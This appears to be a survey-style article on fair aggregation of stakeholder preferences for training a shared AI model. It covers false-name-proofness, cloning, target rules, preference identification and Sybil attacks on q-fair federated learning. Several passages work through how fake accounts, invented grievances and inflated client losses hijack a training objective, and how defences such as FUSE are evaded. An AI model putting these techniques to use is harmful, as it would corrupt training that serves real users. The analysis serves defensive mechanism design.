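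A duplicated group label is closer to a copied option, because merging two entries for the same members doesn't remove any people or evidence. But two associations with the same preferences and different members should each add to the headcount, so a designer needs to know each group's members as well as its preferences.

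## What should happen when new participants appear?

A developer who can't tell new people from new accounts has to train on an objective that responds to both the same way. In economics, population monotonicity limits how real newcomers may affect the people already present, and false-name-proofness requires that nobody gain by inventing newcomers. These requirements are closely related, and power-mean objectives satisfy neither.

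### Newcomers and solidarity

William Thomson introduced population monotonicity in 1983 in work on bargaining. In *Fair Allocation Rules*, Thomson (2007) derives it from a broader idea of solidarity: when circumstances change and no one in particular is responsible, as when new people arrive, either no one should end up worse off than before or no one should end up better off.

If the group has a fixed sum to divide, newcomers need a share, so nobody already present should gain. Equal division meets this condition because when a third person joins two others, each original member's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If newcomers bring large benefits to everybody, all existing members should gain.

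A power-mean objective for a shared model fails the test even when the newcomers are honest. Suppose two people want opposite things, their utilities always sum to 1, and the exponent p is 0. Each gets 1/2. Then a third person arrives who wants what the first wants. By the cloning formula, the first person's utility rises to 2/3 and the second's falls to 1/3, so the arrival helps one and harms the other. This happens for every finite p below 1.

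### Fault or responsiveness?

The person who dropped to 1/3 has a reasonable complaint, since neither they nor the person who gained did anything to bring the newcomer in. There is also a practical worry, because members who gain or lose from each arrival have a reason to recruit allies and keep opponents out.

But population monotonicity, which would avoid this complaint, is very restrictive. When two people's utilities always sum to 1, any change to the model helps one and harms the other, so the requirement allows no change. If 999 people join the first side and nobody joins the second, the lone opponent must still get 1/2. The requirement covers only the two original people, not the 999 newcomers, whom the model is also meant to serve.

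Solidarity is more convincing when there is something to divide, because existing members then give up part of their shares to provide for newcomers. Even then, it can be too strong a requirement. Thomson reports that when a group divides several goods, no efficient rule that leaves nobody preferring someone else's bundle can always satisfy population monotonicity. A newcomer can use a shared model without anyone giving anything up, and the arrival can change only the compromise. An objective that counts people has to change when the number of people changes, so when newcomers are honest, the violation looks like responsiveness rather than a fault. But if an ally's arrival helps an existing member, that member has a reason to invent allies.

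### False-name-proofness

*False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) defines a rule as false-name-proof if each participant does best by reporting their true preferences under one identity, whatever the others report and however many identities that participant could use. The definition covers both false accounts that copy their owner's preferences and false accounts that report invented ones.

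Resistance to exact copies is a weaker property, which Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) call "false-name-proofness" in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*. They call the full property "strong". They regard copying as the simplest manipulation, since it takes no more thought than refreshing a web page and choosing the same option again.

*Unfolding the mystery of false-name-proofness* (Bu, 2013) shows that a rule is fully false-name-proof if it treats all participants alike, never rewards lying about preferences and is population monotonic. If population monotonicity means that newcomers never make anyone already present better off, then adding false accounts to an honest report can't help their owner, because the rule treats those accounts as newcomers. Changing the honest report as well can't help either, because the rule never rewards lying.

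The converse also holds if nobody is ever indifferent between two options. Whenever a newcomer's arrival would help someone already present, that person could gain by inventing the newcomer. A false-name-proof rule therefore can't let anyone already present benefit from a newcomer's arrival, even when the newcomer is real.

### An example on a line

Suppose developers can set an assistant's level of caution anywhere from 0 to 1. One person's ideal is 0, another's is 0.6, and each person's utility is 1 minus the distance between their ideal and the chosen level. Max-min picks the midpoint between the lowest and highest ideals, which is 0.3. The second person then opens one extra account and uses it to report an ideal of either 0.6 or 1. The table shows the level each objective selects when every account has equal weight.

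| Objective | No extra account | Extra account at 0.6 | Extra account at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Any level from 0 to 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| p = 0 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| p = −1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Max-min | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Max-min resists cloning, but a manipulator can still exploit it by adding a fake participant with a more extreme preference. Any number of extra accounts at the manipulator's own position of 0.6 would leave the choice unchanged. A single account at 1 moves the choice from 0.3 to 0.5, which cuts the manipulator's distance from it from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises the other person's from 0.3 to 0.5.

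Inequality aversion makes the invented grievance effective. At a level of 0.3, both real people have a utility of 0.7, while the fake account at 1 appears to have only 0.3. At p = −1 that account has more than five times the influence of an exact copy, and under max-min it has all the influence. At p = 1 the extreme report has no advantage over a copy, but a copy already gets the manipulator everything they want. With these utilities, the plain average selects the median ideal, which Todo and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. If three people have ideals of 1, 2 and 3, the median is 2, but the first person can move it to 1 by adding two copies.

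The manipulator at 0.6 could also have moved the choice to 0.5 by reporting an ideal of 1, without creating a false account. A false account is more useful when the developer already knows the person's real preferences, for instance from years of use.

An honest newcomer at 1 would have the same effect as the false account, helping the person at 0.6 and harming the person at 0, so max-min violates population monotonicity too. But in that case a max-min designer wants the outcome to move to 0.5, because the move reduces the newcomer's distance from the outcome from 0.7 to 0.5.

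### Does it pay to take part?

Under a third requirement, participation, nobody should be worse off for joining honestly than for staying away. Power-mean objectives satisfy it when each person is a separate unit with equal weight. Before someone joins, the developer picks the model that scores best for everybody else. Any other model scores no better for those people, so it can win after the person joins only if it serves the newcomer at least as well as the original choice. Ties aside, this also holds for max-min. The same reasoning applies to a second account with the same preferences, so copying oneself never leaves a person worse off under these objectives.

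Participation can fail when the units are group averages. Suppose a max-min objective treats groups A and B as units, and A starts with one member.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Existing member of A | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Newcomer to A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Group B | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Without the newcomer, X wins because its minimum is 0.4 and Y's is 0.3. Once the newcomer joins, A's average under Y rises to 0.55, so Y's minimum becomes 0.5 and Y wins, even though both members of A prefer X. Someone in B could cause the same switch by opening an account in A and reporting high satisfaction, so a manipulator can gain from faking satisfaction as well as grievance.

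People can also gain by staying away from markets, but for a different reason. In Thomson (2012), *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation*, a trader withdraws with their goods and later shares them with a partner who stayed, and both may end up better off. Users of a shared model have no goods to share afterwards, so staying away helps them only if it leads to a better model.

### Which combinations are impossible?

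Bonifacio and Fioravanti ask which voting rules satisfy participation and also resist exact copies. Suppose a voter adds a copy of their own ballot. Because the rule resists copies, the voter must like the original result at least as much as the new one. Because the rule satisfies participation and the added ballot has the same preferences, the voter must also like the new result at least as much as the original. If voters are never indifferent between two options, the two results must be the same. Repeated ballots therefore never change the result, so these rules ignore how many people hold each opinion, which is also the drawback of applying Tideman's condition to voters.

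A rule that satisfies participation and resists copies must also be anonymous, meaning that it ignores who cast which ballot. But it can't be neutral, meaning that it treats all options alike, if voters may rank the options in any order. The conflict appears with just two options and two voters, one who prefers X to Y and one who prefers Y to X. Swapping the names of X and Y turns each ballot into the other, so an anonymous rule must choose the same winner as before, while a neutral rule must choose the other option. The rule therefore has to favour some option in advance.

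Random choice doesn't help much. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a result that Vincent Conitzer proved in 2008 for rules that satisfy participation, anonymity, neutrality and full false-name-proofness. Every such rule sometimes picks an option at random and otherwise draws two options at random. If all voters prefer the same one of the two, that option wins, and if even one voter disagrees, a coin toss decides. With only two options, each therefore has an even chance of winning when the vote is 999 to 1.

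No deterministic rule can be fully false-name-proof if voters may have any ranking and at least three options can win. Bu showed that full false-name-proofness implies both anonymity and strategy-proofness (nobody gains by misreporting their preferences). Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that only a dictatorship is strategy-proof under these conditions, and a dictatorship isn't anonymous.

Limiting what people may want makes more rules possible. Bonifacio and Fioravanti consider voters who choose a set of objects, which could be a list of principles for a model. They add three conditions to participation and resistance to copies:

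- any set can win;
- only each voter's favourite set matters;
- the rule treats all objects alike.

No rule satisfies all five conditions if voters may have any preferences over sets of principles. Some rules do if preferences are separable, meaning that adding a principle to any set improves it for a voter exactly when the voter likes that principle on its own. A voter who would welcome either of two principles but not both together doesn't have separable preferences.

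Two of the rules that work are simple. One adopts every principle that at least one voter wants, and the other adopts only principles that all voters want. A single voter can therefore impose any principle under the first rule or block any principle under the second.

Another rule in the paper counts each different favourite set once and adopts the principles that appear in more than half of them. Exact copies therefore have no effect, but a voter can still manipulate the rule by inventing different reports. Suppose three voters' favourite sets are {x}, {y} and the empty set. No principle appears in more than half of them, so the rule adopts nothing. If the first voter opens two more accounts and reports {x, y} from one and {x, z} from the other, x appears in three of the five sets and y in only two, so the rule adopts the first voter's favourite set, {x}.

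Bonifacio and Fioravanti also prove that if even one non-separable preference is allowed, at least one rule that satisfied all five conditions no longer does. Separable preferences are the limit in this sense, but they point out that some rules may still satisfy the conditions on some larger sets of preferences.

### Target rules

Good rules also exist for single-peaked preferences, where options lie along a line and each person has an ideal point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (De, Panda and Pramanik, 2026) describes target rules for such preferences. The designer fixes a target in advance. If the target lies between the lowest and highest ideal points, the rule selects it. Otherwise, the rule selects the ideal point closest to the target.

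Suppose the target is 0.2. If the participants' ideals are 0 and 0.6, the rule selects 0.2, and no false account can change that. If their ideals are 0.4 and 0.6, it selects 0.4. The person at 0.6 would prefer a higher level, but adding accounts at 0.6 or 1 has no effect. An honest newcomer at 0 would move the choice to 0.2, which is worse for both existing participants. A newcomer can move the choice only towards the target, and only when every existing ideal is at the current choice or further from the target on the same side, so an arrival never helps anyone already present.

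Ching and Thomson showed that target rules are the only efficient rules on a line that are population monotonic, as Klaus and Protopapas (2020) discuss in *Solidarity for public goods under single-peaked preferences*. A rule is efficient if no other choice would help someone without harming anyone else. Todo and colleagues proved that target rules are also the only efficient and anonymous rules that are false-name-proof, and that they satisfy participation. So for efficient and anonymous rules on a line, population monotonicity and false-name-proofness are equivalent.

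De and colleagues arrive at nearly the same rules from different assumptions. They allow some people to be indifferent between all levels, and require that no two people can gain by misreporting together. If there are at least three people and every level can be chosen in some situation, the only rules that meet this requirement are target rules with a default for when everyone is indifferent. The similarity makes sense because an indifferent person who votes as a friend asks has the same effect as a false account.

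These rules resist false names by ignoring how many people hold each ideal. The outcome depends only on the target and the lowest and highest ideals. Suppose one person is at 0, 99 people are at 1 and the target is 0. The rule selects 0, for a total distance of 99, although selecting 1 would reduce the total to 1. Todo and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the total distance under any false-name-proof rule, even a randomised one, exceeds the lowest possible total by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of people.

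A designer who wants to protect the worst-off person gives up much less by adopting a target rule than one who wants to maximise the average. A target rule always selects a point between the two extreme ideals, so the largest distance from anyone's ideal is at most twice what max-min would achieve.

A lottery can do better still by selecting the lowest ideal with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed this lottery and showed that the expected largest distance is at most 1.5 times what max-min would achieve. Todo and colleagues then proved that the lottery is false-name-proof when people care about expected distance. In the example with ideals of 0 and 0.6, the person at 0.6 has an expected distance of 0.3. Adding a false account at 1 brings the midpoint closer but also creates a 1/4 chance of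 selecting 1. These effects cancel, so the expected distance remains 0.3.

Target rules also give the designer a power that other rules leave to the participants. The designer chooses the target, and its position can matter more than the views of 99 people out of 100. An AI developer might use the model's existing behaviour as the target, which would favour whoever the model already serves well. Klaus and Protopapas cite similar results for rules that combine people's rankings of several options, where efficiency and population monotonicity lead to rules built around a status quo.

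People's wishes for a model rarely lie along one line, which creates a further difficulty. In *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures*, Todo, Okada and Yokoo (2019) study options arranged in a network, where people prefer options fewer steps from their ideal. Target rules still work on trees, which are networks without loops. On a single loop, efficient and false-name-proof rules exist for up to five options but not for six or more, unless the choice is random. On a grid, they exist only if one of the two dimensions has two settings. If an assistant has three levels of caution and three lengths of answer, and people measure distance by counting steps on that grid, no rule is both efficient and false-name-proof.

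## Which objectives resist which moves?

False-name-proof rules work only when people's wishes have a simple structure, such as positions along a single line. Most designers will therefore keep using a welfare objective. Their first defence is to choose one that isn't affected by the moves they expect, and a complete defence exists against splitting and merging.

### An objective that regrouping cannot change

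Suppose a designer uses the same exponent p inside groups as between them, instead of plain averages inside, and weights groups by headcount. This objective is a matched nested mean. If a group has c of the n people, its utility U satisfies

Uᵖ = (1/c) × (sum of uᵢᵖ over the group's c members)

and its term in the objective is

(c/n) × Uᵖ = (1/n) × (sum of uᵢᵖ over the same members)

Each group's size cancels, so adding up the terms for all groups gives (1/n) times the sum of uᵢᵖ over all individuals. The objective therefore equals the power mean over individuals, however the designer divides them into groups. At p = 0, the same proof works with logarithms in place of powers, and the objective is the one adapted earlier from Chae and Heidhues. Grouping also has no effect under max-min, because the lowest of the groups' minimums is the lowest individual utility.

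In the earlier example at p = −1, group A consists of A1 (10% of all people, with utility 0.2) and A2 (30%, with utility 0.6), and B has the other 60%, with utility 0.8. When each group's utility was the plain average of its members' utilities, splitting A lowered the score from 0.645 to 0.571. If the harmonic mean is also used within groups, A's utility is 0.4 and the score is 0.571 whether or not A splits.

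Few other objectives have this property. In 1930 Andrey Kolmogorov studied means that stay the same when every value in a subset is replaced by the subset's mean. He showed that if such a mean is also continuous, increasing and symmetric, it must transform each value, take a plain average and reverse the transformation. Among these, only the power means double when every utility doubles.

Park and colleagues' rule, which applies the exponent to e raised to the reward, is another Kolmogorov mean. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) applies the same formula to a model's losses, with a parameter called the tilt in place of the exponent. The paper also describes a two-level version, with one tilt between groups and another within them, and proves that it reduces to the individual-level version when the two tilts are equal.

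### How the usual design breaks the match

The usual design takes a plain average within each group (an exponent of 1) and uses a lower exponent between groups. It therefore gives a group's worst-served members no extra weight within the group until a split separates them from the rest.

The opposite mismatch reverses the incentives. Suppose a designer scores each group by its worst-off member, then averages the scores across groups, weighted by headcount. While A is whole, its weight of 0.4 applies to A1's score. After a split, A1 has a weight of only 0.1, so A1's members would want to stay merged.

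Equal group weights also break the match, even if both exponents are the same, because regrouping changes how much each member counts.

Research on tilted losses has also used mismatched tilts. The experiments in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) apply a tilt between classes and between annotators, but in effect use a tilt of 0, the plain average, across the samples within each class or annotator. Statistical theory gives no reason to prefer this mismatch. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) derives a guarantee about performance on new data that holds for all combinations of tilts at once, so a designer can match the tilts and keep the guarantee.

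### Seven objectives and five moves

In the next table, "resists" means the move cannot change how the objective ranks models, "exposed" means it can, and "partly" marks an effect with a limit explained in the text. The exponent in the first three rows is finite and below 1. Headcounts include each account once, even if it appears under two labels, and copied accounts join their owner's group.

| Objective | Duplicated labels | Copied accounts | Accounts that invent low utility | Splitting along real differences | Imposed merging |
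|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group weights, plain averages inside groups | Exposed | Partly | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Headcount weights, plain averages inside groups | Resists | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Matched nested mean | Resists | Exposed | Exposed | Resists | Resists |
| Max-min over groups | Resists | Partly | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Max-min over individuals | Resists | Resists | Exposed | Resists | Resists |
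| Plain average over individuals | Resists | Exposed | Partly | Resists | Resists |
| Average of the worst-off tenth of people | Resists | Exposed | Exposed | Resists | Resists |

When a label is duplicated, the second label gets its own weight only under equal group weights. Headcount weights don't give it one, max-min uses no weights, and the objectives over individuals use no labels.

If an objective gives every account equal weight, people can gain influence by copying their accounts. Equal group weights and max-min over groups don't depend on a group's size, so nothing changes if every member of a group makes the same number of copies. But if only one faction makes copies, it can shift the group's average. Copying doesn't affect max-min over individuals, because copies can't change the lowest utility.

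Copying can change an objective based on the worst-off tenth even when the people copying themselves are well off. In a population of 100 with the same proportions as in the example, the worst-off tenth is the 10 people in A1. If each of B's 60 members opens two extra accounts, the total rises to 220 and the worst-off tenth grows to 22. A1 fills 10 of those places and A2 fills the other 12, so A1's share of the influence drops from 100% to 45%. B's members gain if A2's wishes are closer to their own than A1's are.

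The matched nested mean is much more vulnerable to invented low utilities than the usual design, which uses headcount weights and plain averages. Suppose one false account claims a utility of 0.02 in the same population of 100, with p = −1. Under the usual design, adding the account to B lowers B's average from 0.80 to 0.79 and raises B's share of the total pull from 37% to 38%. Under the matched nested mean, the account alone has 85% of the total pull, because no plain average dilutes its report.

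A designer can limit this with a floor on utility. If the formula treats any utility below 0.1 as 0.1, the account's share falls to 19%. But the floor also reduces the protection for real people whose utility is below 0.1.

Max-min over individuals is the easiest to manipulate, since a single account at the bottom takes all the influence. Using the worst-off tenth instead limits the damage, because one false account among 100 real people gets only about a tenth of the influence. To fill that tenth, a manipulator needs 12 false accounts if there are 100 real people, and about 111,000 if there are a million. The plain average gives each account the same weight however low its utility is, so inventing a dissatisfied account gains no more influence than copying an existing one. But a manipulator may still use a false account to exaggerate how much better one model is than another, unless the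 designer limits the range of utilities.

**Splitting and merging.** The matched nested mean and the objectives over individuals depend only on individual utilities, so splitting or merging groups doesn't change them. The other three average utilities within each group, so they change when a split exposes a badly served subgroup or a merger hides one. If all groups have equal weight, splitting a group also increases its members' total weight, and merging groups reduces it.

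### Why ignoring duplicates means ignoring numbers

Max-min over individuals is the only objective in the table that fully resists copied accounts, and any other rule that did so would share its main drawback. Suppose a rule ranks models by the utilities they give people, treats everyone alike, and never changes its ranking when someone adds or removes an exact copy of a person. Model X gives one person a utility of 0.8 and a million others 0.2, while Model Y gives the one person 0.2 and the million others 0.8.

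The million people are exact copies of one another, so the rule must give the same ranking after all but one of them are removed. Each model then gives one of the two remaining people a utility of 0.8 and the other 0.2. A rule that treats people alike must rank the models equally, although Y serves a million people well and X serves only one. More generally, if copies never change a model's score, the score can depend only on which utility levels occur, not on how many people are at each level.

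The choice narrows further under the mild condition that the score never falls when one person's utility rises and everyone else's stays the same. Only the lowest and highest utilities can then matter. Suppose three people have utilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Moving the middle person to either 0.2 or 0.8 makes them a duplicate of someone else and leaves only those two levels, so both changed lists have the same score. The original list's score must lie between those two scores, so it is also the same.

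A rule that averages the distinct utility levels avoids this result by violating the condition. It gives utilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 a score of 0.57, but raising the second person's utility to 0.8 reduces the score to 0.5. Manipulators could also evade the rule easily, because it would count accounts at 0.800 and 0.801 as having distinct levels.

An objective that ignores how many people a change affects can forgo large gains. Suppose a new model would raise a million people from 0.5 to 0.9 and lower one person from 0.4 to 0.39. Max-min over individuals rejects it. The matched nested mean accepts it unless p is below about −57. A finite exponent therefore limits how many people's gains one person can block, but it does this by counting people, and a designer who cannot tell accounts from people has to count accounts instead.

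### The price of using individual utilities

The matched nested mean requires a utility for each person, on a scale comparable between people. If one person's 0.2 means the same as another's 0.4, the formula gives the first person too much influence. The zero point also matters, as it does for groups.

Individual estimates are also noisier than group averages. If a person's true utility is 0.5 but a few unlucky ratings put it at 0.25, then at p = −1 that person gets four times the influence they should. Averaging within groups cancels much of this noise, which is a practical argument for the usual design. Partially pooling individual estimates towards group averages could also reduce the noise, but then the groups would affect the objective again.

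If an objective compares groups by regret instead of reward, their rewards don't need a common zero point, though they still need a common unit. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) defines a group's regret as the reward it would get from a model trained for it alone, minus the reward it gets from the shared model, and minimises the largest regret across groups. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes both terms equally, so its regret stays the same.

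Regret does not prevent manipulation by merging. Suppose two groups of equal size want opposite things, and their utilities always sum to 1. If they are listed separately, at least one always has a regret of 0.5 or more. If they merge, their average utility is 0.5 under every model, so their regret is always 0 and neither group affects the objective any longer.

### What one comparison per person can reveal

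A designer who wants individual utilities also has to learn them from limited data. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) observes that preference datasets typically don't record which annotator made each choice, so researchers may have only one yes-or-no answer per person. The survey by Halpern and colleagues concludes that such data cannot support more egalitarian objectives, even in restricted models of preference.

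In the survey's example, one response gives everybody a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both have an average utility of 2, but the geometric mean is 2 for the first and 1.73 for the second. To choose between them, a designer needs to know how utility is spread across people, which a single comparison from each person doesn't reveal.

Ge and colleagues prove this in a model where each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. For example, suppose half of one population likes long answers, the other half dislikes them just as strongly, and nobody cares about jokes. In a second population, jokes divide people in the same way and nobody cares about length. An inequality-averse designer should avoid extreme lengths in the first population and extreme amounts of humour in the second, but both produce the same data because every comparison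 splits 50–50. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the problem remains when people choose with random error, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Two comparisons per person can tell these populations apart. If researchers ask each person two questions that mainly concern length, people in the first population will be consistent, choosing the longer answer both times or the shorter one both times. In the second population, small differences in humour will decide both answers, so they need not match. Ge and colleagues prove that, with enough people, two comparisons each identify the entire distribution of preferences. The result relies on several conditions:

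- Utility is a weighted sum of known features, and each person's list of weights, seen as a vector, has a length of 1.
- The available prompts and responses are varied enough for researchers to pose a comparison in any direction of the feature space.
- The two answers from one person stay linked.

The fixed length assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. The theorem therefore takes for granted much of the comparability that the matched nested mean requires, and more data could not test the assumption, because a person who cares twice as much about everything makes the same choices. (The main proofs assume that people choose without error, but Ge and colleagues extend the two-comparison results to random errors.)

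Asking each person just once whether they prefer one response to another by more than a fixed margin also identifies the distribution, without a second comparison. This works for almost any margin. Chidambaram and colleagues report a similar result when each person picks their favourite of three responses, provided the responses vary enough.

### How much data would this take?

Identification assumes unlimited participants. Ge and colleagues also calculate how many are enough for a given accuracy. That number grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, both for learning the average preference from one comparison per person and for learning how preferences vary and correlate from two. For the next level of detail about the distribution, the number that guarantees this accuracy grows with the square of the number of features if each person makes three comparisons, but with the eleventh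 power if each makes only two. These are upper limits, so better methods might need fewer people.

A designer may not need the whole distribution of utilities to estimate the geometric mean. Ge and colleagues replace the logarithm with a polynomial, whose average depends only on a few moments (the averages of utility, its square, its cube and so on). If all utilities lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the error is at most about 4% with two moments and about 0.3% with four. If utilities range from 0.01 to 1, the error could still be about 12% with ten moments. The method is therefore least precise when some people may be served very badly, which is also when inequality aversion matters most.

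### Firm disagreement or random answers?

Researchers can also learn about disagreement by repeating a question. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) lists three situations that would each split anonymous answers 50–50. Everyone may be choosing at random between two answers, the population may have two firm camps, or the question may force a choice when nobody has a preference.

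Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes firm camps from random choice. If people choose at random, one person's two answers differ half the time, just as two people's answers do. In firm camps, one person's answers never differ, while two people's still differ half the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the one-person and two-person rates is always half of the persistent disagreement, which they define as the variance between people's average answers. To separate random choice from having no preference, researchers must let people decline to choose.

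The method assumes that a person's two answers are related only through their preferences. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it for consistency would appear to have a firmer view than they do. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data that satisfied their assumptions.

### Is the plain average any easier?

Under the conditions set by Ge and colleagues, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Without those conditions, it may be impossible to determine even the plain average. Halpern and colleagues point out that when people choose with random error, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the share who prefer one response to another doesn't determine the average difference in reward.

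For example, suppose 70% of people prefer response Y to response X by a reward of 1, and the other 30% prefer X by 4. In the Bradley–Terry model, Y wins about 52% of comparisons, although X's average reward is higher by 0.5. If everyone instead preferred Y by 0.07, Y would still win about 52% of comparisons, but its average reward would be higher than X's. Anonymous comparisons of X and Y cannot be used to tell these populations apart.

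*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related limit. Without information about who gave each answer, no method that minimises an average loss over the data, as maximum likelihood does, can reliably estimate the variance of these differences between people, however large the dataset.

Keeping each person's answers linked solves part of this problem, but it also lets a false account that answers several questions claim an unusual combination of preferences that current models serve badly. In the model of Ge and colleagues, the fixed length of the weights prevents the account from claiming stronger preferences than anyone else, but not from claiming a low utility.

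## What evidence is there from real machine-learning systems?

The closest experiments come from federated learning, in which many devices or organisations, called clients, train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each of these clients works out how the model should change to fit its own data and returns that change, called an update. The server then combines the updates. Clients are the stakeholder units here, and a client's loss, which measures how badly the model fits its data, takes the place of utility.

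Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, adapted an inequality-averse rule from network engineering. Their objective, q-fair federated learning, minimises the weighted sum of the clients' losses, each raised to the power q + 1. A client's influence is therefore its weight multiplied by the qth power of its loss. At q = 0 this gives the plain average, and at q = 1 a client with twice the loss of another of equal weight has twice the influence. Very large values of q give max-min. In their experiments, q-fair training cut the variance of accuracy between devices by 45% on average without lowering average accuracy.

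### What a client gains by inflating its loss

Clients calculate their own losses, so they can overstate them. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues point out in *FedMGDA+* (2020) that a client can take over max-min training by adding a constant to its loss or scaling the loss up. Q-fair training has the same weakness, though the effect is smaller when q is small.

Suppose ten clients have equal weights, losses of 0.5 and updates of the same size. One client raises its loss to 5, either by adding 4.5 or by multiplying by 10. The table shows that client's share of the total influence.

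| Objective | Honest loss | Adds 4.5 | Multiplies by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 10% | 10% | 53% |
| q = 1 | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| q = 2 | 10% | 92% | 99% |
| Max-min | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Adding a constant to a client's loss leaves the client's update unchanged, so it affects the client's influence only through the fairness weighting. Multiplying the loss also multiplies the update, which gives the client more influence even under a plain average.

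Hu and colleagues' remedy compares each client's loss with its own loss in the previous round, which cancels any added constant. It also scales all updates to the same length, so a client gains nothing by making its update larger. The server then looks for a change that makes no participating client worse off. A false client can exploit this condition by sending the exact opposite of an honest client's update, because no change then helps both and training stalls. The server can reduce a client's power to block training in this way by limiting how far each client's weight can move from a preset value. In a review of the field a year later, *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* (2021), Shi, Yu and Leung still considered accurately identifying malicious clients an open problem.

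### False clients in q-fair training

In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how false (Sybil) clients can affect q-fair training and tested a defence of the same name. In each round they sampled 10 of 100 honest clients. In the attacked runs they added four Sybil clients, which sent 4 of the 14 updates. They set q to 1 and ran every test with five random seeds on four standard datasets: CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects), MNIST (handwritten digits), EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and AGNews (news articles sorted by topic).

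The false clients used seven attacks. Two reversed the honest clients' average update, and one sent random noise. Three shifted the average while keeping the false updates close to the honest ones. The last copied the update of the worst-served client in the round and enlarged it. Each cell below gives the model's final accuracy in per cent, first without protection and then with FUSE.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | EMNIST | AGNews |
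|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 / 82 | 95 / 94 | 64 / 79 | 82 / 82 |
| Reversed average | 76 / 79 | 93 / 93 | 75 / 80 | 64 / 80* |
| Reversed and enlarged average | – / 81 | – / 92 | – / 79 | – / 81 |
| Random noise | 14* / 82 | 63* / 94 | 2* / 80 | 27* / 82 |
| Disguised shift (ALIE) | 63 / 78 | 94 / 94 | 54* / 80 | 73 / 79 |
| Disguised shift (Min-Max) | 15* / 82 | 49* / 94 | 44* / 79 | 40 / 81 |
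| Disguised shift (Min-Sum) | 14 / 82 | 56* / 94 | 27* / 79 | 45* / 81 |
| Enlarged copy of the worst-served client | 43* / 81 | 69* / 94 | 66 / 79 | 76 / 82 |

An asterisk marks an average over fewer than five runs, and a dash means there was no complete result. Sun and colleagues stopped runs that collapsed and left them out of the averages, so the starred figures probably understate the damage.

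The unprotected method's 64% accuracy on EMNIST without an attack is misleading. The mean and standard deviation (34.5 points) are what we would expect if four runs reached about 79% and one stayed at chance level. This also explains why some attacked results in that column look better than the unattacked one.

The attacks did the most damage to the people the objective is meant to protect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients fell from 67% to 2% under two of the disguised attacks. With FUSE, that accuracy was 74% without an attack and averaged at least 68% under each of the seven attacks.

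Sun and colleagues also tested the attack most like cloning, in which false clients send exact copies of a badly served client's update. This lowered accuracy by only one or two points, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of what cloning achieves. If the copied client has twice the loss of each of the other nine, four copies raise its share of the influence from 18% to 53% at q = 1. In image recognition this may do the others little harm, because every client benefits from correct labels. But when people disagree about how an assistant should answer, a copied group could gain while the others lose, without any fall in average performance.

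### Why need and inflation look the same

In this system the server doesn't receive a client's loss separately, partly because that would reveal more about the client's private data. At q = 1 it receives only the update already multiplied by the loss. Suppose an honest client has a loss of 2 and an update of length 3, so it sends a vector of length 6. Another client has a loss of 1 and an update of length 3 in the same direction, but doubles the result before sending it. The server receives identical vectors from both clients, and the vectors don't show which client is badly served and which is pretending to be.

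A defence that rejects the largest updates will therefore remove many of the clients that fairness weighting is supposed to help. In FUSE, the server also keeps 20 correctly labelled examples of each class and uses them to work out how training on each class would change the model. It first rejects updates that are implausibly large, then those that don't match the change expected from any mixture of the classes.

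Sun and colleagues checked which clients FUSE and two earlier defences, H-nobs and BOBA, rejected during the first 300 rounds. H-nobs filters updates by size. BOBA also looks for mixtures of classes but doesn't account for fairness weighting. "High-loss" means the 20% of honest updates with the highest losses. The ranges cover the four datasets.

| Defence | High-loss honest updates rejected, all attacks | High-loss honest updates rejected, worst attack | False updates rejected, all attacks |
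|---|---|---|---|
| H-nobs | 22–36% | 70–92% | 61–69% |
| BOBA | 0–6% | 0–22% | 14–37% |
| FUSE | 0–10% | 0–68% | 86–99.8% |

The 68% comes from AGNews, where one of the disguised attacks (ALIE) escaped detection in all 300 rounds. All four clients that the server rejected in each round were therefore honest.

These results also depend on giving the server the correct number of false clients. When Sun and colleagues set it to expect four and there were none, it rejected four of the 10 honest clients in every round. Accuracy changed by less than three points on the three image datasets, but the high-loss clients kept only 53 to 79% of their influence. A flexible threshold rejected 3 to 6% of honest clients when there was no attack, but caught 71 to 79% of false ones instead of 88 to 97%.

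An attacker who knows the defence can do more damage. False updates designed to pass both tests reduced final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82% to 66%.

FUSE would be hard to apply to stakeholder groups because it relies on the server having correct answers. A developer can collect trusted examples of handwritten digits, but usually learns what a group wants only from the group's own reports.

### How much damage comes from the fairness weighting?

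The FUSE study leaves this question open because its only attacked runs at q = 0 used a defence. Those runs also covered only one dataset, one seed and two attacks. Random noise and reversed updates could also damage a plain average, and Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single malicious client easily manipulated a plain average.

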